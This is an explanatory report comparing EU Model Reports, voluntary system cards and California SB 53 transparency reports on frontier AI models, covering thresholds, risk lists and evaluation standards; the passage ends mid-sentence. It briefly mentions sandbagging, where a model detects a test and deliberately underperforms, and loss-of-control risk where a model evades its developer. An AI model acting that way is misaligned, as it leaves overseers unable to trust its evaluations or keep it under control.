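# Safety reports on frontier AI models: the EU Model Report, voluntary system cards and California's SB 53 transparency report

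## The three kinds of report and their legal standing

A safety report on a frontier AI model describes how the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, what the tests found, and what the developer did to limit the harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, built by companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They can write software, answer expert questions in biology and work through long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, so governments and outside researchers want to know what a developer has learnt about a model by the time it goes on sale.

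Developers now put that information into three kinds of document. They publish system cards, which some call model cards, with new models by custom, without any legal duty to do so. Developers that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") send a Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report") to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report whenever they release a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one.

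All three reports describe much the same testing of the same model, but lawmakers expected the EU Model Report and California's transparency report to add something to the system card. Whether they do depends partly on who can require each document and who can read it.

### Basic terms

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it still does after its developer adds protections. The simplest kind is a set of questions with known answers. Other evaluations give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful output. A human uplift study compares how well people do at a dangerous task with and without the model's help. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives all of these as examples of suitable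 methods.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, for example with better prompts, tools or further training. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to draw it out. A model that refuses every question about a pathogen will do badly on a biology test but may still know a good deal, and anyone who later finds a way around the refusal will get that knowledge. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to elicit an ability to judge whether a low score is reassuring.

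Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. Developers filter users' prompts and the model's answers, restrict some functions to vetted customers, and train models to refuse certain requests. The Code calls these measures "safety mitigations" and covers protection of the model against theft separately, under "security mitigations".

A framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It covers all of the developer's frontier models and sets rules such as the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A report then applies those rules to one model. OpenAI has had one, its Preparedness Framework, since 2023. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes a further Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices line up with legal requirements, including the Code. The Code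 and SB 53 both require the developers they cover to have a framework, in different forms. The Code's signatories give theirs to the AI Office unredacted, while large developers under SB 53 must post theirs on their websites.

The EU term "systemic risk" means large-scale risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that can spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The SB 53 term "catastrophic risk" is narrower. It means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. An external evaluator is a person or organization, independent of the developer, that tests the model.

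### System cards

The system card grew out of the model card. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every trained model should come with a page or two on what it was for and how well it worked. They cared above all about fairness, and wanted developers to show how accuracy varied between groups, such as people with different skin types. Their examples were a program that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored online comments for toxicity.

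A model card for a smile detector needed only a page or two. Large language models can do many more things, so developers have far more to test. Their safety also depends on the filters and usage rules around them, which is one reason for the term "system card". OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long, and much of it covered attempts to get the model to help with weapons, disinformation and hacking. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages.

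No law created system cards, and the developer has always decided what goes into them. Their readers include outside researchers, journalists, rival companies, officials and customers. OpenAI lists system cards among the resources it offers to businesses preparing for the EU AI Act, so these voluntary documents already have some regulatory use for other companies.

The leading companies have mostly kept to this custom, but not always. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. That may well have been a fair judgement, but it was the company's own, and no outsider had the authority to overrule it.

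### The EU Model Report

The legal basis for the EU Model Report starts with the AI Act, a regulation that binds every company that places a covered model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 55 sets extra duties for providers (the Act's word for developers) of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not list tests, provide a template or mention a Model Report.

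The Code supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced ones. The main part of the transparency chapter, which is unrelated to California's transparency report, is a form for technical details such as a model's size, training data and energy use.

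The Safety and Security chapter consists of ten commitments, which run roughly in the order of the work. A signatory:

- writes a framework (Commitment 1);
- identifies the systemic risks of a given model, analyses them with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable (Commitments 2 to 4);
- puts safeguards in place and secures the model against theft (Commitments 5 and 6);
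- reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report (Commitment 7);
- assigns responsibility for risk inside the company, reports serious incidents, and keeps records and publishes summaries (Commitments 8 to 10).

Under Commitment 7, the developer describes the model and how it is meant to behave, justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and documents the risk analysis, evaluations and safeguards. It attaches any available reports from external evaluators. It also tells the AI Office about anything in the model's development that changes the understanding of AI risk more broadly, such as a training technique that yields unexpected gains. The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may take up to 15 more business days, but it must first send an interim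 report with the justification and the information about broader risks.

Developers usually leave a system card unchanged after release, but a signatory must update its Model Report when something materially undermines the case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. Unlike a system card, the full Model Report goes to the AI Office rather than the public, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The signatory must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

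Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign has the same Article 55 duties as a signatory, but it must show by other adequate means that it meets them. It does not owe the AI Office a Model Report as such, though it must still keep technical documentation under Article 53, which for these models includes evaluation results. In return for signing, companies get a commitment from the European Commission, made in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A late or thin Model Report is therefore an obvious place to begin investigating a signatory.

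Signing gives no immunity either. Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A developer could in principle deliver a complete Model Report and still breach Article 55 if it handled the risks inadequately.

Most of the companies relevant to this report have signed the Code. Kroet (2025) in Euronews counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore produce Model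 Reports like the others, but has to prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations.

Commitment 7 currently affects fewer firms than the length of that list suggests, because many of those listed are small or specialised and probably have no model with systemic risk.

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had still not signed a year later. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. Their absence alone does not show that they refused to sign, and the Act still applies to them if they place covered models on the EU market.

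The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers gave it information and it pressed them to improve their practices. The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025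 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### California's transparency report

SB 53 is the smaller successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, beginning with requirements that companies publish information about their systems, but took no position on any particular bill.

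Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put their recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as filling a gap left by the federal government and as a model for the rest of the country. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, though legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering similar bills.

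The California legislature gave its reasons for SB 53 in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It credited the major developers with voluntarily making frameworks an industry best practice, but found that "not all developers" provide reporting that is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Its remedy was "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

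SB 53's reporting requirements are fairly modest. Every frontier developer, a category defined by the computing power used in training, must publish a report before or when it deploys a model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Much of this is basic product information. Large frontier developers, those above a revenue threshold, must also include safety information. They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which external evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework.

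Under SB 53, a developer can comply by putting the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The act prescribes no format, so the standardisation mentioned in its findings amounts to a common list of topics. A company that already publishes a long system card may need to do little more than check the card against that list. A company that publishes nothing, or wants to skip a card for a particular release, has more to do.

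SB 53 also changed the legal standing of the system cards that companies were already publishing voluntarily. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies wherever the developer makes the statement, so a materially false or misleading sentence about bioweapons risk in a system card can now put the company in breach of the law.

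The transparency report is separate from what developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). That office receives reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers give it confidential summaries of the risks from their own internal use of frontier models. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The act contains no general start date, so it followed California's default rule that a statute takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after enactment.

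California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with a short list of contents. EU law requires the underlying safety work, but the Model Report, which is much more detailed, is required only under a code that companies may decline to sign.

| Document | Author | Reader | Legal force | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer of the model | Anyone | None of its own; may serve as the SB 53 report | None; a custom that grew out of the model cards of 2019 |
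| Model Report | Signatory of the Code, for each covered model | AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | Voluntary commitment, used to show compliance with binding duties under Article 55 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 transparency report | Every frontier developer, with risk summaries from large ones | Anyone | State statute | 1 January 2026 |

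## Which models, releases and risks must be reported

The AI Act and SB 53 both select models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Compute is a crude guide to danger, because two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in ability. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The two laws also differ over which releases count and which harms a developer has to consider. No threshold applies to system cards, because each developer decides which releases to publish them for.

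### The EU test

The Act's rules on models cover only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. A model that only plays chess is not covered, however much compute was used to train it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

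The safety duties, including the Model Report, apply only to a much smaller group, models with systemic risk. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a text consolidated to July 2026.

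The guidelines include a formula for estimating compute from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak it achieves. With the figures from one of the Commission's examples (10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a peak of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation), the chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks and reach California's 10^26 in nearly eight months.

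As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even examples they later discarded. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where a larger "parent" model is used to teach a smaller one, they can also leave out the parent's training. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability and stay below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria such as the number of users.

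A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the deadline can fall before training starts. The developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it bears the burden of proof. It could support its case with benchmark results that place the model well behind the leading ones, but not with good safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

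The Model Report is due when the developer places the model on the EU market, meaning it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples include access through a programming interface, a public download, a chatbot on a website and a copy installed on a customer's own computers. A launch limited to a few selected customers can therefore also require a report. Open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt.

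A company that modifies another developer's model can also become responsible for it. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In 2025 it expected few modifications to reach that level.

### The California test

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, has become a large part of the cost of building frontier models, so a law that counted only the original run would leave out a growing share of the training.

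California has no equivalent of the EU's presumption. A developer cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is unremarkable, and the state cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This makes the test easy to apply but easier to avoid, for instance by distilling a large internal model into a smaller one for sale.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic product information, but only large ones must add risk summaries. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a big company from avoiding the summaries by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company that passes $500 million in March can leave out the summaries until the end of December.

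Deploying a model triggers the report. Deployment means letting anyone outside the company use, copy or modify the model, or build it into other software. Access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company can give an unreleased model to an external evaluator without first publishing a report. Early access for business customers is harder to classify, since they usually send feedback but mainly want to use the model for their work. The word "primary" suggests that collecting feedback along the way would not be enough for the exception to apply.

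These numbers may change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider thresholds used elsewhere, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The current test is weak on verification because developers often keep their training compute secret. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the EU threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The California review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

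### Which risks count

The Code requires every signatory to assess four named risks and to search for others (Samwald et al.). SB 53 has a closed list, and a risk on it counts only if a single incident could exceed the law's threshold for casualties or property damage.

| Risk | The Code | SB 53, above its harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Named; covers attacks and accidents | Covered if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon |
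| Cyber offence | Named; covers help to human attackers | Covered if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Named | Covered if the model evades its developer's or user's control |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting alone | Not named; may come under loss of control or the wider search | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Named | Not covered as such |
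| Fundamental rights and harm to society | Developer must search for such risks | Not covered as such |

The two lists are most alike on weapons, although California excludes information that people can find in "substantially similar form" without an AI model. That exclusion would cover a recipe copied from a textbook, but probably not a working plan that a model assembled from forty separate papers.

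The Code and SB 53 both cover cyberattacks, but SB 53's cyber category is limited to models that act on their own. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to find flaws in hospital software and write the attack code, with a gang member directing each step. The Code covers this case because its definition includes making large attacks easier for people to carry out. SB 53's cyber category excludes it, even if patients die, because the gang closely supervises the model. Most criminals who use AI today still direct the model themselves, so a developer that assessed only what California requires could overlook the more familiar kind of attack.

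Manipulation is the biggest omission from SB 53. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers. A clear example would be a foreign government using a model to run thousands of fake personas that persuade people not to vote. SB 53 would not cover this because it would cause no deaths or property damage. A manipulative model would meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk only if it also did something listed there, such as committing a billion-dollar fraud without human oversight.

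Harms that build up gradually raise a similar problem. Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to consider, among other examples, risks to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health and democratic processes, as well as sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. A chatbot that slightly worsened the mental health of millions of users could do enormous damage without causing the single incident that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

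The Code's wider search does not guarantee a full analysis of such risks, however. The developer first draws up a broad list, then keeps only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Among other things, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. A developer might list racial bias, for example, and then drop it because older and weaker models are just as biased. It must describe its search in the Model Report, so the AI Office can at least challenge the reasoning. The developer cannot drop the four named risks in this way, and for each of them it must also define measurable tiers based on the model's abilities. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

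### When the report is due

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. In the EU, a signatory must approve its framework internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, but the 15-business-day extension can let it launch with only an interim Model Report. Voluntary system cards have no deadline. OpenAI never published a separate system card for GPT-4.1. Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 that it described as experimental, and published the model card in April. Under SB 53, that label alone would not postpone the report on a frontier model, because offering an experimental model to the public is still deployment unless the main purpose is development or evaluation.

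### Four invented cases

Suppose a company sells access, in both Europe and California, to a model trained with 4×10^25 operations, which is four times the EU threshold and less than half of California's. For many large language models, the European Commission accepts an estimate of training operations equal to six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 330 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes to about 4×10^25, and an error of 30% either way would still leave it between the two thresholds. A signatory would have to give the AI Office a Model Report, while a non-signatory would still have its duties under Article 55. California does not require a transparency report for this model, however rich the company is. In late 2026, the company could reasonably argue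 to the Commission that such a model is no longer among the most advanced, since the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. It would still have to comply unless the Commission agreed.

A second company has annual revenue of $300 million, including affiliates. It uses 8×10^25 operations in pre-training, the main training run, and another 4×10^25 in reinforcement learning. Pre-training alone puts the model over the EU threshold, so the company must produce a Model Report if it has signed the Code, whatever its revenue. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps" provide less detail, but it uses EU definitions of company size, not California's $500 million revenue threshold.

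In California, reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.2×10^26, which makes this a frontier model, but the company's revenue means that it owes only the short report. It could have released the model straight after pre-training without publishing anything under SB 53. The result also depends on how the company counts compute, because reinforcement learning uses it both to generate the model's attempts and to adjust the model afterwards. If half of the 4×10^25 used for reinforcement learning went into generating attempts and the company left that half out, its total would be exactly 10^26, and the law covers only models above that number. The natural reading of the law is that both halves count, because it refers simply to computing for reinforcement learning. A company of this size also risks less by miscounting, since the act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply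 only to large frontier developers.

A third company, this one large, trains a model with 5×10^26 operations and uses it only internally. California does not require a transparency report, because the company has not made the model available to a third party. The company must still cover the risks of that use in its confidential summaries to OES.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models deployed only internally, and sets out the arguments on both sides. The argument against coverage rests on the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to AI systems, which combine a model with other software, when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, and a provider's own use in the EU can count as putting into service. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition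 of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The case for covering internal models rests largely on recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into one of the provider's own AI systems and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this describes most serious internal use, since a model can do little useful work until the company connects it to tools, data and computers. Leaving internal models out would also be odd, because the Act could then apply to a company's simpler internal systems but not to its most powerful ones.

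The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A later sentence, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore treats the exception as unavailable to these models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines are more cautious, listing internal use as placing on the market only where it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

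The company's best course therefore depends on what the model does. If the model helps to run a service that European customers use, the company should assume that the Act applies and, if it is a signatory, prepare a Model Report. If the model only runs experiments in an American laboratory, the company has a much better case for not reporting it. The company might also rely on the Act's exemption for models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo considers that exemption narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. The exemption would probably be hard to claim for a model that helps to design the company's next commercial model.

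The last company has already reported a model and now makes a minor update, such as extra training to shorten its answers. Neither law requires a new report. The EU treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, even if it is sold under a new name. A signatory therefore updates its existing Model Report, and has to do so promptly only if something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Shorter answers normally wouldn't do that, but extra training that noticeably improved the model's hacking ability would, and access to new tools or more computing time for each answer could. The signatory would then have to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

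In California, an existing model needs a new report if the company has "substantially modified" it. SB 53 does not define the phrase and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide, so each of them in effect sets its own threshold and can then be held to it.

A series of minor updates can add up to a major one. The EU partly addresses this with an update that signatories owe every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed at all, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model for every risk they have identified. To count as similarly safe or safer, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think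 it riskier. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full assessment. A model that meets this test from the start still needs a Model Report that justifies the comparison, but its developer need not publish a summary. California requires no periodic update, so a company could change a model a great deal over a year without publishing a second report, as long as no single update was "substantial".

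## How much an evaluation write-up must contain

Under the EU Code, a developer must give the AI Office enough detail about each test to check the developer's conclusions. Under SB 53, it can publish little more than the conclusions. In a voluntary system card, one developer could publish a single percentage for a test that another describes in ten pages.

### What the two laws require

Measure 7.3 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires a Model Report to include all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The developer must describe the tests and tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines (people's scores on the same test). It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant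 evaluation, and describe the access and other resources its testers had.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is worded much more loosely. The act does not define the "summaries" of risk assessments and results that large developers must publish, or set a minimum length for them. It does not mention tasks, scoring, elicitation or baselines. A few sentences on each risk could well be enough. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

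The Code is less strict than its list suggests, because one of its recitals makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk. A developer can therefore write less about a model that is clearly far from dangerous. The developer also makes the first judgement about which evaluations are "relevant". Nobody has settled how much is enough. The AI Office co-authored a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can inform people about risks without excessive burden. The European Commission's *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which announced the paper, says that the question "is not straightforward".

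If a Model Report has too little detail, the AI Office can ask for more. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and must provide it on request. California's act has no similar procedure for a reader who finds a summary unhelpful.

### Why the details matter

The rule on reporting all relevant results makes it harder for developers to publish only the reassuring ones. A developer might run six cyber tests, find that the model does badly on four and very well on two, and publish accurate results for only the four. Developers can also be selective within a single test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn about developers that report only results with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

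Readers need a description of the tasks to know what a score measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included the results of 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. A high score would be far more worrying if they tested planning. One sample question, with the dangerous details blacked out, would have helped a good deal.

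The answer format can change the finding. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of diagnosing problems in laboratory procedures, and had the model choose one answer from a list. o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report came out before SecureBio published that recommendation, so the company had not ignored it, but anyone who read only the report would have missed the improvement.

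Developers often use another AI model to mark free-text answers, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that such graders favour answers from their own model family. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Without that check, a reader cannot tell how much of a score reflects the grader rather than the model being tested.

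Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model's average rises from 47% to 64% when testers add better supporting software, allow it more resources and keep the best of five answers. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and the tools that customers are likely to connect to the model. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately does badly. A low cyber score from a plain chat window would therefore be weak evidence of low risk, because a serious criminal group would connect the model to hacking tools.

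A human baseline helps readers see whether a score is high or low. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. It included no human comparison, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. However, the experts had faced a harder format than the model on one test, which weakens the comparison. This is why McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe the people behind a baseline and any differences between the human test and the model's.

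Comparing versions of a model helps separate what it can do from what its safeguards prevent. Testers use a version with few or no safeguards to estimate what an attacker could do after getting past them, but that estimate can be too low. In one earlier OpenAI model card, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training that removed refusals had also damaged the model's abilities. A reader who saw only the lower scores would have underestimated the model.

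The version with safeguards also needs rigorous testing. Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires deeper testing the more the developer relies on the safeguards to judge the risk acceptable. The developer must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. For example, a filter that blocks ordinary questions about malware may fail against someone who splits the request into twenty harmless-looking pieces.

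Random samples of transcripts let the AI Office check why a model got its score. A transcript might show that the model failed because a tool crashed, or that it succeeded only because someone had left the answer in a file. If a faulty tool spoiled one attempt in five, five random transcripts would have a 67% chance of including a spoiled attempt. If it spoiled one in twenty, the chance would be only 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. The AI Office can request a larger sample, and the developer must in any case include particular transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk.

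Finally, a poor score may reflect the testers' working conditions. Appendix 3.4 requires a team with both technical skill and knowledge of the risk being tested, and gives a relevant PhD or three years of directly relevant work as example qualifications. Testers need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its written reasoning. They also need time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. If a Model Report shows that the testers had only four days, the AI Office has good reason to doubt a low score.

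### The Code's quality standard

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the score is accurate for the test as the developer ran it. Software bugs or leaked answers in the training data can ruin it. The Code's glossary suggests ways to demonstrate it, such as using a large enough sample, measuring statistical significance and repeating the test under different conditions. Because these are only suggestions, a signatory could argue that a Model Report without a margin of error still meets the standard. That argument would be reasonable for a model that solved none of 500 easy tasks, but weak for one that scored close to a danger threshold.

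External validity means that a test score fairly predicts what would happen outside the test. A model that breaks into undefended practice networks may fail against a bank whose security staff are watching. It could also do better in real life if attackers gave it more time than the testers did. The Code suggests that developers document how varied their test environment is and how it differs from the real world.

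An evaluation is reproducible if another team using the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results. Developers can seldom make evaluations of dangerous abilities publicly reproducible, because the tasks themselves may help attackers. Publishing a test can also spoil it by letting its answers into later models' training data. The Code therefore lets a developer demonstrate reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office the materials or by having an independent team successfully repeat the evaluation.

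A developer can meet one part of the standard and miss another. For example, a model might get almost the same score every time on a multiple-choice quiz about network security, yet that score might still be a poor guide to whether the model can break into a network.

### An invented cyber evaluation

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can attack computer networks. In each of 40 tasks, the model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden file. It makes five attempts at each task, 200 in all. It succeeds in 124 attempts (62%) without safeguards and 16 (8%) with them. Security professionals succeed 45% of the time. The company has set its danger threshold at 70%, measured without safeguards.

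The model is better than the professionals, and 62% is below 70%. But the company cares about attacks in general, and a different set of 40 tasks would probably have produced a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has an interval of 74% to 89%. Another model's score of 87 would therefore be weak evidence that it was better.

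For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the usual approximate margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.62 and n = 200, the margin is about 7 percentage points, which gives a range of 55% to 69%. The company can apparently rule out its danger threshold, but only narrowly.

This calculation treats every attempt as independent, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If a model has learned how to exploit a particular flaw, it will probably succeed each time; otherwise, it may fail all five times. If all five attempts always had the same result, the company would effectively have 40 results instead of 200. The margin would grow to about 15 points and the range would widen to 47–77%, which includes the threshold.

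That is a limiting case, and it cannot be exactly true here because 124 is not a multiple of five. But even slight agreement between attempts at the same task can change the conclusion. Statisticians measure this agreement by a correlation, which is 0 for independent attempts and 1 for identical ones. With five attempts per task, a correlation of r multiplies the margin by √(1 + 4r), so a correlation above about 0.1 brings 70% into the range.

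*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Repeated attempts give a very good estimate of the first. The estimate of the second has a wider interval because it also depends on which questions the testers chose. The invented company needs the second estimate because real attackers will not confine themselves to its 40 practice networks.

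A minimal SB 53 summary of this evaluation might read:

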